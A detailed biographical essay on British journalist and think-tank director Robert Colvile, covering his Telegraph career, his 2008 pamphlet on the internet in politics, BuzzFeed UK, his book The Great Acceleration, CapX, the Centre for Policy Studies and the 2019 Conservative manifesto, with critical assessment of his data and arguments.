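# Robert Colvile: a professional biography, from the Daily Telegraph to the Centre for Policy Studies

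## The Telegraph years and a first study of the internet in politics, 2004 to 2014

Robert Colvile is a British journalist and author who has directed the Centre for Policy Studies (CPS), a think tank, since October 2017. He joined the Daily Telegraph in 2004, became the first news director of BuzzFeed UK in 2015, and published *The Great Acceleration*, a book on the speed of modern life, in 2016. That autumn he took over CapX, a comment website owned by the CPS. He co-wrote the Conservative Party's 2019 election manifesto and has had a weekly column in the Sunday Times since June 2020.

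### Jobs at the paper

The Daily Telegraph is a British national newspaper with a long history of supporting the Conservatives, and the Sunday Telegraph is its sister title. On his website, Colvile lists spells as a sub-editor (who checks and cuts other people's copy), news reporter, technology writer, features editor, editor of the science page, leader writer (who writes the unsigned editorials that state the paper's own view) and columnist. He finished by running the comment department, which commissions and edits signed opinion articles, for both print and online.

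The list gives no dates, and only one of these jobs has a firm date. In February 2008 the website ConservativeHome introduced him as a features editor and leader writer, so he was writing editorials within about four years of joining. According to an author biography in World of Books' *Books by Robert Colvile*, he supervised the Daily Telegraph's Science and Digital Life pages, and edited comment at the Sunday Telegraph while in his twenties.

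Accounts of Colvile's last title at the Telegraph differ. His own site gives it as "Associate Editor (Comment)". Speakers for Schools' *Robert Colvile* lists him as head of comment, and Civitas Institute's *Robert Colvile* gives him that job at both the daily and Sunday papers. LoveReading's *Books By Robert Colvile* lists him as head of comment at the daily and its website, and comment editor of the Sunday. These accounts are probably compatible, since associate editor is a rank on a newspaper and head of comment is a job.

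Colvile told the House of Lords, in the evidence session Select Committee on Communications' *The internet* (2018), that technology had been one of his main areas in ten years at the Telegraph. He later told the Select Committee on Communications and Digital, in *Freedom of expression online* (2021), that policing the paper's comment threads "was appalling".

Outside the paper, Colvile had by early 2008 served as part-time director of Direct Democracy, a think tank that advocated moving power from central government to local voters. He was also a research fellow at the CPS for many years, writing for it alongside his journalism. Keith Joseph and Margaret Thatcher founded the CPS in 1974, the year before Thatcher became Conservative leader. It is on the centre-right and has had links with the party since its founding. Colvile described it to the Lords in 2018 as a free-market think tank promoting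 "opportunity, enterprise, aspiration and ownership".

### "Politics, Policy and the Internet"

The CPS published Colvile's first long work on technology in February 2008. The Bodleian Library's catalogue lists it directly after a pamphlet by Jill Kirby on the government's "hidden agenda to control our lives", and not long after one on the 266 ways in which the state can enter a home. Colvile's subject was newer, but his conclusion was similar. According to the pamphlet's summary, which the German site Achgut reproduced, in the digital age "the individual, and not the state, will be the master".

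Colvile based his forecast on an analogy with broadcasting. Radio and television changed how politicians spoke and campaigned in the twentieth century, and he argued that the internet would do the same in the twenty-first, gradually but inexorably. Decades passed between the invention of television and the arrival of politicians with an instinct for it, such as Thatcher and Tony Blair. He expected a similar lag with the internet, which makes his forecast sensible but also hard to prove wrong.

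Colvile put the core of the argument into a signed Telegraph article, which openDemocracy republished in edited form. *Political elites have failed to adapt to the internet age* identified two properties of the web that he thought had "genuinely revolutionary consequences". One was openness. A politician who tells two audiences different things relies on neither finding out, but a searchable archive of everything he has said lets anyone compare the statements in seconds. Official information is open too, so a mother in her study can look up the same health or education figures as a minister in Whitehall and publish her own conclusions.

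The other was tone of voice. Colvile borrowed a phrase from Dave Winer, one of the first bloggers, who held that the web favours "the unedited voice of a single person". The people who do well online are the best informed, the wittiest, the rudest or the most honest, and all of them are "palpably human". But politicians had trained themselves for hostile broadcast interviews and for the ten-second clip on the evening news. The guarded language that gets a minister through an interview with Jeremy Paxman seems evasive online.

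Based on these two properties, he advised the parties to change their mindset from "send" to "receive". Their sites were static stores of press releases, and he wanted the parties to copy the bloggers and campaign groups, who answered their readers and built communities.

The article is a fair sample of how he wrote about technology for a general reader. It opens with money (Barack Obama had just raised almost $1 million a day, most of it online, while British parties had barely enough to get by) and then moves to a statistic about students. He explains each abstract claim through a person doing something ordinary. He was interested in what the technology does to the people who use it, and the article contains almost nothing about how it works.

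Colvile then wrote a series for ConservativeHome, whose readers were largely party activists, on what the argument meant for MPs, parties, campaigners and policy-makers. He recommended that parties become more agile and decentralised, and win people over through single issues and lively prose. He argued that MPs could regain some of their lost standing because the web could connect them directly with their constituents' concerns, though most had not noticed. Policy-makers would face closer scrutiny. If government released its data, outsiders could do much of the analysis that only officials had been able to do, and the internet could become the main forum for proposing new policies and gathering support for them.

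Colvile used cases to argue that campaigners had the most to gain from the internet. In 2002 the American senator Trent Lott praised Strom Thurmond's 1948 presidential campaign, which had stood for racial segregation. Most newspapers and broadcasters let the remark pass, but bloggers circulated it until Lott had to recant. In Britain, ConservativeHome's readers led the revolt that stopped Michael Howard from restricting democracy within the Conservative Party. Colvile also described how HSBC backed down over higher charges after students organised on Facebook. Laurie Pycroft, a teenager from Swindon, founded Pro-Test, a group defending animal research, largely from his bedroom.

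In all these cases, the internet made it easier to find allies. Colvile cited Mark Penn, Hillary Clinton's chief strategist, for the idea that a group making up barely 1% of the population can now find each other and campaign together. Families of soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan once had to go through the Army or a local paper to reach one another, but two bereaved mothers had since set up a website for them. The argument is good, but Colvile overstated it in places. He credited Pycroft with transforming the country's attitude to animal testing "almost single-handedly", but offered no measure of that attitude before or after. His examples are also all campaigns that worked. He mentioned the petitions to make Borat or Jeremy Clarkson prime minister, but did not count the petitions that failed.

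### The figures

In the opening article of the ConservativeHome series, Colvile based his case for urgency on demographic data from the Office for National Statistics. Fifteen million households had internet access, and 67% of Britons used the internet. (He gave the 15 million as 61% of the population, but it can only be 61% of households.) Internet use varied sharply with income and age. Among people earning up to £10,400 a year, 51% had never used the internet, compared with 6% of those earning £36,400 or more. Among people aged 65 and over, 71% had never used it.

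Colvile argued that those numbers, which a sceptical party official could have read as a reason to keep printing leaflets, were changing fast. The figure for the over-65s had been 82% only a year earlier, and he expected the 97% of university students who were already regular users to keep the habit.

His figures on party websites drew far more attention, but they should be read with some care. They covered June to November 2007 and came from Hitwise, a firm that estimated each site's share of web traffic. The version on ConservativeHome contains an obvious error, which the pamphlet corrects. Darren Lilleker, a scholar of political communication, quoted the passage from page 13 in his review of the pamphlet.

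| Party website | Share in the ConservativeHome article | Share in the pamphlet, as quoted by Lilleker |
|---|---|---|
| British National Party (BNP) | 0.0022% | 0.0022% |
| Conservatives | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| "Labour" (one entry) | 0.00051% | 0.00051% |
| Liberal Democrats | 0.0043% | 0.00043% |
| "Labour" (another entry) | 0.00018% | 0.00018% |
| Greens | 0.00012% | 0.00012% |

Colvile's headline claim was that the site of the BNP, a far-right party, had as much traffic as all the other major parties' sites combined. The ConservativeHome figures contradict this, because they would give the Liberal Democrats alone nearly twice the BNP's share. With the pamphlet's figure the claim holds, because the other five entries total 0.00224%, almost exactly the BNP's 0.0022%. The pamphlet also lists Labour twice. One of the two entries presumably belongs to another party, which doesn't affect the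 total but means that the BNP's lead over Labour was either about fourfold or about twelvefold. The Daily Mail's report, excerpted in History News Network's *Pro-white, anti-immigrant BNP website 'the most popular in politics'*, gave the BNP 51% of hits to party sites, which roughly matches the pamphlet's figures. It also said the BNP had seven times the traffic of Labour and the Liberal Democrats, which doesn't match any of the shares on page 13.

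Even the BNP's share was only about 22 parts in a million. Few people read party websites, and the independent political blogs were not large either. Guido Fawkes and Iain Dale's blog together had 45% of the readership in their market. Colvile concluded that the British blogosphere had "not yet found its voice" and thought the BBC's huge news site was one reason. He also looked at Google searches. For most of the period he examined, Gordon Brown attracted fewer searches than Chantelle, the winner of Celebrity Big Brother in 2006. There were more searches for "council tax" than for "Gordon Brown", and far more for "NHS" than for "Parliament". People cared about what politics could do for them and had little interest in politicians, which supports his single-issue advice better than any of the data on party website traffic.

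### Was the BNP really ahead, and why?

The BNP's lead was already known by February 2008. Mick Fealty (2007), in *BNP outperforms every other party political website in Britain*, had noted a Telegraph colleague's story about it the previous October and asked why the big parties did so badly. Colvile added an explanation, which is the weakest part of the pamphlet.

Part of the BNP's lead came from the way Hitwise counted. Mark Pack (2009), in *How David Lammy has exaggerated the BNP's popularity*, reported that Hitwise had confirmed it compared only the parties' national domains. The Liberal Democrats also had hundreds of local and regional sites on other domains, which together drew several times the traffic of the national one, whereas nearly all of the BNP's visitors went to a single address. Pack was correcting a Labour MP, not Colvile, but his objection applies equally to the 2007 data.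 Sampling error matters less. The blogger Guido (2009), in *Latest Online Data Shows BNP Not Top*, thought Hitwise inexact on absolute numbers but very good on relative share.

Then there is the question of what drew the visitors. The Daily Mail attributed to the pamphlet the view that the BNP's site flourished because people could leave messages and talk to each other there. John Naughton, who writes about technology, took it to show that the BNP was the only party making serious use of the net. In the Telegraph Colvile had been more guarded: the site was not "brilliantly slick", and it led because the mainstream parties had left the field open. The blog EU Referendum, in *Politics, policy and the internet* (2008), disputed the whole link. The BNP's site was hardly interactive, it pointed out, and did well by being informative, so Colvile's own best example counted against his advice to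 "receive". (The same post caught the Telegraph's sub-editors trimming his list of who thrives online. Their pull-quote kept the witty, the rude and the honest, and dropped the informed.)

A later, more mundane explanation may be better. *Visits dont turn into Votes* (2010), by Stand Up to Hate, an anti-BNP campaign and so not a neutral source, used industry figures to argue that traffic to the BNP's site rose when the party was in the news. Curiosity about the party would produce that pattern whether or not the site was any good.

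Lilleker's review questioned whether hits have anything to do with votes or support, the objection that matters most for a political party. He found the report very interesting and agreed that the web had potential, but doubted that starting a blog or joining Facebook would achieve much, or that a politician could be "palpably human" online and something else on television. In *The 2008 digital campaign in the United States*, written the same year about Obama's campaign, the academics Nick Anstead and Andrew Chadwick (2008) argued that the challenge was as much one of institutional design as of adopting the latest technology. If they were right, a change of mindset at party headquarters would not have been enough. The pamphlet seems to have been well received within politics, and the World of Books biography lists George Osborne, the future chancellor, among those who praised it.

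### What came of the predictions

The Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, surveyed MPs' internet use a year later, and the results supported his diagnosis. *MPs 'talking, not hearing online'* (BBC News, 2009) reported that 83% had a website but only 11% wrote a blog, and fewer than a quarter used social networks. The polling firm Savanta (2009) used Colvile's word for the fault in its summary, writing that MPs who did use the interactive tools often used them in passive "send" mode.

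The ranking of the parties' own sites had changed by March 2010, two months before a general election. The Conservatives led that month with 150,000 unique visitors, ahead of the Liberal Democrats on 115,000 and Labour on 114,000, according to UK Online Measurement Company figures that Stand Up to Hate quoted. This fits Colvile's claim that the mainstream could overtake the BNP if it tried, but the approaching election would have sent people to the big parties' sites anyway, and the figures come from a different firm that used a different measure.

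Colvile was right about openness, and events moved faster than he had suggested. Prospect's *How Twitter poisoned politics* (2018) describes how Emily Thornberry, Labour's shadow attorney general, tweeted a photograph of a house in Kent hung with England flags at 3.12 one afternoon in November 2014 and had resigned from the front bench by 10.30 that evening. The effect on ordinary citizens has been milder than the pamphlet's summary promised. In a survey for Demos' *Social media now playing a hugely consequential role in UK politics* (2016), 20% of adults on social media thought that it helped them to express their views and be heard, and 26% said that engaging with politics there made them more likely to vote. Those shares are respectable, but they don't show that social media has become the key forum for making policy.

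In 2008 Colvile predicted that both the rudest and the best-informed people would thrive online. This came true, but in a way he disliked. When he spoke to the Lords in 2021, he saw a growing divide between the two. He said the internet still rewarded deep and specialised work, but its emotional rewards went to the "short, shouty and punchy", and he knew charming people in politics who turned into "complete raving nutcases" online.

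In describing the individual's mastery of the state, the pamphlet's summary left out the companies that would own the online platforms where people talked. In 2021 Colvile complained to the same committee that government was regulating speech by proxy through those companies, and that Apple was taking 30% of the transactions on its phones. He admitted to a sentimental attachment to the early web, which he and others had expected to stay "open and lovely", before the companies built their "walled gardens".

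## BuzzFeed UK and the book on the speed of modern life, 2015 to 2016

Colvile's next employer, the American company BuzzFeed, got its readers through those platforms. It made lists, quizzes and funny pictures that people shared with friends on social networks. Its British site opened in March 2013 with a staff of three. By January 2015, when Colvile joined, it was recruiting from newspapers. In *News, jokes and listicles* (2015), the media scholar John Jewell named him, Emily Ashton of the Sun and Heidi Blake of the Sunday Times among the journalists who had left newspapers for BuzzFeed.

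### News director at BuzzFeed

The site was growing quickly. According to Nieman Lab's *London calling* (2015), it had about 50 staff by March 2015, 35 of them editorial, and drew 18.8 million unique visitors that February, up from 13.4 million a year earlier. Colvile's post of news director was new. His website's biographical page, *Who I Am*, describes the job as overseeing coverage of the 2015 general election and all the site's other news. He presumably reported to Luke Lewis, who edited BuzzFeed UK. The news team included five political reporters under the deputy editor, Jim Waterson, and three investigative reporters under Blake.

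Lewis told Nieman Lab that he would rather cover the election by sending reporters out to get "small scoops" than compete on elaborate graphics. In February the reporter Siraj Datoo waited outside a Conservative fundraising auction, talked to guests as they left and got hold of the programme listing every lot. He reported that donors had paid £220,000 for a week in a 17th-century Spanish fortress and £210,000 for a statue of Margaret Thatcher. The Guardian, the Telegraph and the Independent cited the story. In March Waterson interviewed David Cameron, the prime minister, about housing, the televised debates, Snapchat and *Game of Thrones*. The interview was presumably an example of what Colvile had meant in 2008, when he told politicians that they needed to sound human online.

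News also helped BuzzFeed to sell advertising. Much of its income came from sponsored posts in the style of its own articles, and many British brands were warier of these than American brands were. A strategist at the agency Starcom Mediavest thought the site would need "more serious stuff" to win them over. But relying on advertisers could also give them influence over what BuzzFeed published. Jewell recounted a New York Times report from April 2015 that BuzzFeed's internal review had found three articles that the company removed after complaints from advertisers or its own business staff. Jewell compared this with Peter Oborne's reasons for leaving the Telegraph, so the problem wasn't limited to new kinds of publisher.

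Colvile probably left BuzzFeed in the second half of 2015. On his website he writes only that he went freelance afterwards, without giving a date or reason. Prospect's author note, *Robert Colville* (a misspelling of his name), describes him as a freelance writer whose book "comes out in 2016", so he had left by early that year at the latest.

BuzzFeed UK changed its management in the summer of 2015. Turvill (2015) reported in June, in *Former Guardian deputy editor Janine Gibson appointed Buzzfeed UK editor-in-chief*, that Gibson would start on 1 August and that Lewis would become executive editor, report to her and run the lists and quizzes. Stuart Millar, who had been Gibson's deputy at the Guardian's American edition, then agreed to join in September as head of news. BuzzFeed's editor-in-chief in New York said that Millar would "head up our news operation in Britain", according to Turvill's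 *Guardian head of news Stuart Millar follows Janine Gibson and James Ball*. That is close to a description of Colvile's job, so a connection is plausible, but neither report mentions him, and he also had a book to finish.

As a freelance, he wrote mainly on politics and technology. He reviewed Bernie Sanders's *Outsider in the White House* for Prospect, contributed to Foreign Policy, and wrote about the themes of his book for the Guardian, Politico, the World Economic Forum, the Economist's magazine 1843 and others. He freelanced until autumn 2016, when he agreed to edit CapX.

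### The argument of *The Great Acceleration*

Bloomsbury published the book in the spring of 2016. On his web page *The Great Acceleration*, Colvile calls the speeding up of the world "the defining feature of our society". He thinks it will make everyone's life better, but that it "brings extraordinary turbulence in its wake".

Colvile attributes the acceleration of modern life to Silicon Valley's cult of disruption (the belief that new firms should overturn old ones), the steady advance of technology, and people's own appetite for novelty and convenience, according to the publisher's blurb reproduced in LoveReading's *The Great Acceleration by Robert Colvile*. The appetite matters most to his argument because it means that people choose acceleration, picking the faster service even though they complain about the pace of life. According to SoBrief's *The Great Acceleration*, an automated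 summary and so a rougher guide than the book, the causes feed each other. Faster technology makes faster services possible, customers come to expect them, and every other firm and public body has to keep up.

Colvile begins with pedestrians. People in a crowd match each other's pace, which depends more on where they are than on their bodies, and people generally walk faster in larger and richer cities. When researchers repeated an earlier experiment in 2006, they found that people around the world walked about 10% faster than before. The example is well chosen because walking faster requires no new device. But it doesn't show that walking faster benefits anyone, and people in rich cities may walk faster for reasons unrelated to wealth.

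To explain the pace of technological change, he draws on Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns", the idea that some capacities, such as computing power, grow by repeated doubling. He illustrates it with the old chessboard puzzle, in which one grain of rice goes on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on, until the 64th square alone needs about nine quintillion grains. Businesses built for steady growth are bad at anticipating this. Netflix survived by moving from posting DVDs to streaming before someone else made it obsolete. But novelty isn't enough. In 2011 Bill Nguyen declared Google finished and launched a photo-sharing service called Color, which soon failed because its potential customers already had Facebook.

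### Minds, friends, culture and news

The science writer Brian Clegg reviewed *The Great Acceleration* for Popular Science Books in 2016. He noticed that in most chapters Colvile first sets out everything alarming about acceleration in some area of life, then explains why the benefits are larger.

The book describes alarming effects of phones and screens on the mind. A notification is rewarding before anyone reads the message, because anticipation is itself pleasurable. People check their phones, lose their train of thought, look at screens late into the night and sleep badly, and tiredness then weakens the self-control they would need to stop. Colvile responds that the brain changes with use, so people can retrain their attention. He also suggests changing their surroundings, and cites a school that started its day later and reported better exam results, especially among disadvantaged pupils.

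He treats friendship in much the same way. According to the Kirkus review of *The Great Acceleration*, he sees the young both as "fragile, narcissistic young adults" and as less materialistic and more socially liberal than their parents. Most teenagers use social media to keep up with people they already know, and he argues that serious trouble usually starts offline. Clegg, who was sceptical of much else, found this part convincing.

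In the chapter on culture, Colvile notes that film cuts have become quicker and pop songs louder, yet 700-page novels and complicated television dramas still sell in huge numbers. He thinks the works in between lose out most. The "long tail" theory held that online shops, with unlimited shelf space, would let obscure books and records find buyers. But in one sample of American sales, most songs sold fewer than 100 copies, while a tiny share of hits took much of the market. Clegg reports that Colvile expects the same in other fields, with a few very well-paid jobs, many bad ones and few in between. That is a serious drawback to weigh against convenience, and Clegg found it hard to share Colvile's enthusiasm after reading it.

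Colvile's example from journalism is the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, after which amateur investigators online wrongly identified a missing student, Sunil Tripathi, as a suspect, and the claim spread faster than anyone could check it. He sets citizen journalism against this, along with BuzzFeed, whose critics, he writes, have not seen "the craft that goes into" its viral posts. Colvile's defence of his former employer did not persuade Clegg. Clegg also objected that Colvile dismissed people's tendency to see only views they share and had little to say about how the platforms that carry citizen journalism control the agenda, a gap also present in the 2008 pamphlet.

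Colvile was a little less cheerful in a talk at the London School of Economics in November 2016. Russo (2016) reported "measured optimism", but also his remark that people felt the way they get information was "kind of broken". He described news travelling faster, journalists' workloads growing and their employers' business models failing. Rosie Millard's column on the book, her last for the Independent in print, illustrates these changes. In *It's official*, Millard (2016) recalled that her first piece for the paper, in 1991, took four days from event to publication, whereas she had just read a review of a musical within an hour of the curtain. She agreed with Colvile that acceleration was mostly good.

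### What speed does to government

Politicians face a new story every few minutes and feel they must respond to each one. According to SoBrief's summary, Colvile thinks this leads to theatrical announcements, hasty policy and sudden reversals, as leaders seek immediate wins when they should be working towards long-term goals. By 2016 his emphasis had changed from 2008, when he wanted the parties to listen and reply more online.

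In his Spectator review, *Fast and furious* (2016), Steven Poole picks out two benefits. Online petitions may give voters more of a say, and government can save a lot of money by having small in-house teams build its computer systems in quick stages, instead of signing the kind of huge contracts that failed in the past. The saving seems real, but neither benefit does much to help a minister who has to announce something by lunchtime. Clegg thought the optimistic endings of this chapter and the one on finance were among the weakest.

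### The flash crash

High-frequency trading is the book's clearest example of speed doing damage. Computers buy and sell shares in tiny fractions of a second, often to profit from very small price differences. On 6 May 2010, American shares lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes, then recovered most of it. The whole episode lasted twenty minutes, according to *Scalpers Inc* in the London Review of Books.

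Colvile uses the crash to show how automated trading, the links between markets and a sudden loss of liquidity (the supply of people willing to trade) can combine. Suppose that one large order pushes a price down. Programs that watch the price sell in response, which pushes it down further and sets off other programs. Firms that would normally buy withdraw because they can't explain the prices, so each new sale moves the price more than the last. Other programs trade on the gap between this market and related ones, which spreads the fall to those markets. The price collapses before a human trader can stop to ask whether anything has happened to the companies, so a clumsy order that would once have cost one firm some money becomes a problem for everybody.

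Experts still disagreed about the cause. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator, blamed a single large, badly timed sale, while many who study the markets blamed high-frequency trading. Both explanations could be right, since a big sale could start a fall that high-frequency trading then spread. Colvile treats the cause as disputed and doesn't condemn all automated trading, some of which helps other investors find a buyer or seller.

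He connects the crash to a broader impatience in finance. Investors held a share for about four years on average in 1940 and for about two months in 2008, and he argues that these shorter holdings discourage companies from spending on research or infrastructure that takes years to pay off. The comparison probably overstates the change, because a program that holds a share for a second pulls the average down even if pension funds keep their shares as long as they ever did.

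For finance, Colvile proposes incentives for long-term investment and automated safeguards. Poole describes this as regulating finance "rather than slamming on the brakes", which fits Colvile's general view that people should learn to cope with speed instead of trying to reduce it. But the most obvious automated safeguard is a rule that slows the market by halting trading when prices fall too far, so his practical advice on finance seems better than his general view.

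### Food, automation and artificial intelligence

Supply chains have a similar weakness. Container ships and digital logistics have made trade very cheap but left so little slack that trouble at one factory can stop production on another continent. Industrial farming has raised food output faster than population has grown, but it has damaged soil and water, and people throw away roughly 30% of what it produces. Colvile doesn't believe that billions of people, many of them poor, will agree to consume less, and he would rather rely on better irrigation, crop science, sensors and indoor farms. Kirkus Reviews found his prescriptions here "a little fuzzy" because he comes close to saying that technology will turn out to be good if it solves climate change.

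Colvile also wrote about automation and artificial intelligence, several years before he covered them in his newspaper column. He argues that automation makes goods cheaper but can put people out of work and move income towards the machines' owners. On AI, he describes the thought experiment of a very capable system told to make as many paperclips as possible. Because it has no other goal, it uses up resources that people need to live, though without malice. Colvile doesn't predict this particular disaster, but uses it to illustrate that a badly specified goal becomes more dangerous as the system pursuing it becomes more capable.

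The paperclip example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Colvile's website includes the book's reading list on a page titled *Joining The Sunday Times*, where he describes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as "Why AI could kill us all, the thoughtful version" and jokes that he "pretty much stole the whole thing". Colvile concludes that people should settle questions of safety, accountability and fair distribution before they deploy such systems. This is stricter than his advice elsewhere, which mostly assumes that society can adapt as it goes along.

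### The reviews

Poole called the book "excellently researched and thoughtful" but doubted its central claim. People in the late 19th century already complained that everyone was in a hurry and nobody had time to talk. He suspected Colvile of extrapolating from one unusual decade, in which the iPhone, Facebook, Twitter and Uber all appeared, and suggested that anyone who thinks everything is getting faster should take a suburban train. Macmillan's sales page for the American edition, *The Great Acceleration*, quotes only his praise.

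Colvile answers the point about trains by accepting that everyday travel is still slow, and that people tend to spend about an hour a day on it however fast the vehicles are. He also knew the history, and his reading list includes Tom Standage's book on the parallels between the telegraph and the internet. But he has no good answer to the point about extrapolation. As Poole noted, Colvile himself says that network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it) have quickly given a few companies monopoly power, and that this might stop disruption from getting ever faster. The blurb's claim that "every aspect of daily life" is speeding up is therefore too strong by the book's own evidence, and a claim about most areas of life would be easier to defend.

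Other reviewers found much of the book familiar. Kirkus Reviews said that James Gleick had identified the central issue 17 years earlier in *Faster*, though it found Colvile useful on what had changed since and liked his "rosier forecast". Colvile himself calls Gleick the father of the genre, and says that *Faster* came out before the internet "really got its hooks into us". Library Journal was much harsher, calling the book "a muddled quilt of popular works" that nearly all readers could do without. The book's reading list is mostly popular non-fiction, but Colvile calls it far from complete, and the British Library's catalogue record, *The great acceleration*, shows 46 pages of references. Clegg praised him for acknowledging his sources as he went.

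Library Journal also complained that Colvile gave marginalised communities a single paragraph, mainly about the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Clegg made a similar but milder criticism, accusing Colvile of "high tech London-based blinkers" for writing about Uber as if it operated outside cities. Colvile admits that people who can't adapt will suffer more of the harm, and he ends by calling for leaders who can ensure that "techno-Utopia for the few does not become dystopia for the many". He concedes the objection more than he answers it. To show that acceleration is good on balance, he would need a way to weigh a cheaper weekly shop against a lost career, particularly when one person gets the cheaper shop and another loses the career. His method of listing harms and then benefits doesn't provide one.

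People in and around Conservative politics praised the book. Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, called it "an indispensable guide to keeping up", and Steve Hilton, once David Cameron's strategist, called it a must-read. Colvile has stood by the thesis. In April 2020 he reviewed Danny Dorling's *Slowdown*, which argued that the great acceleration was over, and welcomed it. In the review, *A cascade of wishful thinking* (The Spectator, 2020), he described his own book as arguing that speeding up was "on balance a good thing".

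## CapX, the Centre for Policy Studies and the Conservative manifesto, 2016 to 2019

In autumn 2016 Colvile agreed to edit CapX, a site that the CPS had launched on 21 June 2014 with Signal Media, a news-monitoring company. CapX published its own comment on politics, economics and business alongside articles selected from 3.5 million blogs, academic journals and news outlets. Lord Saatchi, then chairman of the CPS, said the aim was to show how "popular capitalism" could benefit everyone. The phrase was Margaret Thatcher's, and Colvile later used it as a title.

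### Editing CapX

The Templeton Religion Trust and the Rising Tide Foundation helped to pay for CapX. The trust's *The New Digital Network* records a grant of £1,746,336 to the CPS, running from 15 July 2014 to 14 June 2017, to build "The World's First Curated Free Market Source". That is about £600,000 a year, a lot for a comment website.

Iain Martin edited CapX for its first two years, although some accounts wrongly call Colvile its founding editor. Martin left to start Reaction, a commentary site that opened in June 2016, and took Rachel Cunliffe with him. Colvile took over a site that already had an owner, a purpose and a main grant, though the grant had less than a year to run.

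He described the job as trying "to make the case for free markets" when faith in them was arguably at its lowest since the 1930s. The job drew on his experience at the Telegraph and BuzzFeed, but CapX, unlike those businesses, existed to promote a set of ideas rather than to sell journalism.

### Taking over the CPS

Theresa May called an early general election for June 2017 and lost the Conservatives' majority, while Labour gained seats under Jeremy Corbyn, its most left-wing leader for decades. Tim Knox remained director of the CPS until that October, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Tim Knox*. Colvile succeeded him the same month and stayed at CapX as editor-in-chief.

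In *New job at the Centre for Policy Studies*, Colvile (2017) wrote that many people felt the economy wasn't delivering for them, and that the CPS had to find the language and the policies to change this. He said those policies also had to help the country deal with the upheaval he had described in *The Great Acceleration*. He didn't say what they would be, and ended by asking readers for ideas on "how to save capitalism".

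The programme that followed concentrated on housing, tax, business and welfare. Its first report, *Make Work Pay*, came out in November 2018, and the prime minister attended the reception. In it, Tom Clougherty (2018), the CPS's head of tax, disputed the idea that voters wanted higher taxes, citing a YouGov poll in which only 17% thought that people in Britain paid too little tax.

The main proposal, as Guido Fawkes' *CPS propose universal working income* (2018) explained, was to let everyone keep the first £1,000 they earned each month free of income tax and National Insurance. National Insurance, also a tax on earnings, started at a lower income than income tax, so the change would take 2.4 million low-paid people out of it. The CPS called the policy a "Universal Working Income", a pointed answer to the universal basic income favoured by many on the left, which would go to people whether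 they worked or not.

### "Popular Capitalism"

Colvile drew the programme together in a paper of his own. Its copyright line is dated September 2019, which fits its reference to the "early weeks" of Boris Johnson's government, as Johnson took office in late July. Three of the people Colvile thanked for reading drafts were close to Conservative policy-making: the MPs Neil O'Brien and Rishi Sunak, and Rachel Wolf, who soon afterwards worked with him on the manifesto.

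In *Popular Capitalism*, Colvile applied "Take Back Control", the slogan of the 2016 campaign to leave the European Union, to domestic policy. He argued that capitalism had succeeded because it let people own things and make their own choices. The middle class grew, whereas Karl Marx had expected ownership to collect in fewer and fewer hands. The share of people in China living in extreme poverty fell from two-thirds in 1990 to less than 1% in 2015.

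Colvile conceded that Marx's prediction had begun to look more plausible, because in many industries a few big firms were getting bigger. He repeated his book's explanation that investors who want constant growth push companies to merge, that larger companies can buy more cheaply, and that their suppliers merge in turn to withstand the pressure on prices. He illustrated the harm with an imaginary firm, Bob's Buttons, which has a legal monopoly. It can charge £1 for a button that costs 10p to make, and hold down wages because button-makers have nowhere else to work.

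His real examples were the spectacle maker Luxottica and the drinks companies Diageo and AB InBev. He left out the technology platforms, although he had discussed their monopoly power in his book. Elsewhere in the paper, technology appears mainly as a "race" that people without skills can't win. This was thin coverage from a director who had said that policy must cope with the changes his book described.

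Colvile thought the real inequality was in wealth. The top 1% took 9.4% of income after income tax in 2019-20, up only slightly from 8.8% in 1999-2000. The comparison starts after the steep rise in income inequality of the 1980s, so it doesn't address objections to that rise. His case on housing is much better. Home ownership fell from 70.9% in 2003 to 62.9% in 2015-16, and among people aged 18 to 24 it fell from 36.1% in 1991 to 10.2% in 2016. He concluded that politicians were asking the young "to embrace capitalism when they have no capital".

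He also used polls to show that the Conservatives had failed to persuade voters. Only 19% saw them as the party of low taxes, and 60% thought they weren't on the side of small businesses. The trade publication Government Business highlighted his figures on trust. Between 2018 and 2019, the share of voters who had no trust at all in their MP to help with a problem rose from 40% to 54%, and among people who had voted to leave the EU it rose from 43% to 69%. Colvile blamed the delay to Brexit. That probably explains much of the rise among Leave voters, but distrust also rose from 37% to 46% among Remain voters, few of whom can have been angry about the delay.

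The paper made proposals in four areas:

- On tax, it repeated the Universal Working Income and added a guarantee that everyone would keep at least 51p of each extra pound earned. People moving from benefits into work could lose 75p or more. The CPS therefore also wanted to cut the taper, the rate at which the state withdraws Universal Credit (the main working-age benefit) as earnings rise.
- Businesses with a turnover below £1 million could choose to replace VAT, corporation tax, employers' National Insurance and business rates with a single levy of 12.5% on turnover.
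- A landlord who sold to a tenant would get a third off the capital gains tax bill. The rest of the tax would go to the tenant, up to 7% of the home's value. On a £250,000 home the tenant could receive £17,500 and would need to save another £7,500 for a 10% deposit.
- Welfare would treat people with a good record of work better if they lost their jobs, instead of making them use up their savings first.

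Colvile said that the business levy would cost the Treasury nothing, based on modelling by the consultancy Capital Economics. This is doubtful because the scheme would be voluntary, and the firms most likely to join are those that would pay less. The cost therefore depends on how many others would accept the same bill in return for less paperwork. In a survey for the CPS, almost three-quarters of owners and managers who expressed a preference said that they would, but fewer might do so in practice.

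### Writing the 2019 manifesto

Within weeks of the paper's publication, Johnson had secured an early election for 12 December 2019. Colvile writes on his website that he took leave from the CPS to co-author the Conservative manifesto with Wolf and Munira Mirza. He must have started by November, because the party published the manifesto on Sunday 24 November, the same day the Resolution Foundation issued its response, *Modest manifesto sees Conservatives scrap tax cut promises* (2019). Several biographies, including the one published by the Civitas Institute, must therefore be wrong to date the leave to December 2019. The error may come from confusing the month of the election with when the manifesto was written.

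Mirza ran the policy unit at Number 10 and had been one of Johnson's deputies when he was mayor of London. Wolf had worked for both Johnson and his adviser Dominic Cummings, and was a founding partner of the agency Public First. James Forsyth, then political editor of the Spectator, reported that the two women would "hold the pen". *Making the manifestos* (Hunter and Delgado, 2024) calls the 59-page document a team effort and names Colvile and Wolf among its authors.

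The party wanted to avoid a repeat of 2017, when May's team kept the manifesto secret and its promises on social care and foxhunting did not hold up once published. Johnson put a committee of cabinet ministers in charge of the 2019 manifesto. According to Forsyth, it included the chancellor, the home secretary, the foreign secretary, and the ministers for health, trade and education, whose areas were among Johnson's priorities.

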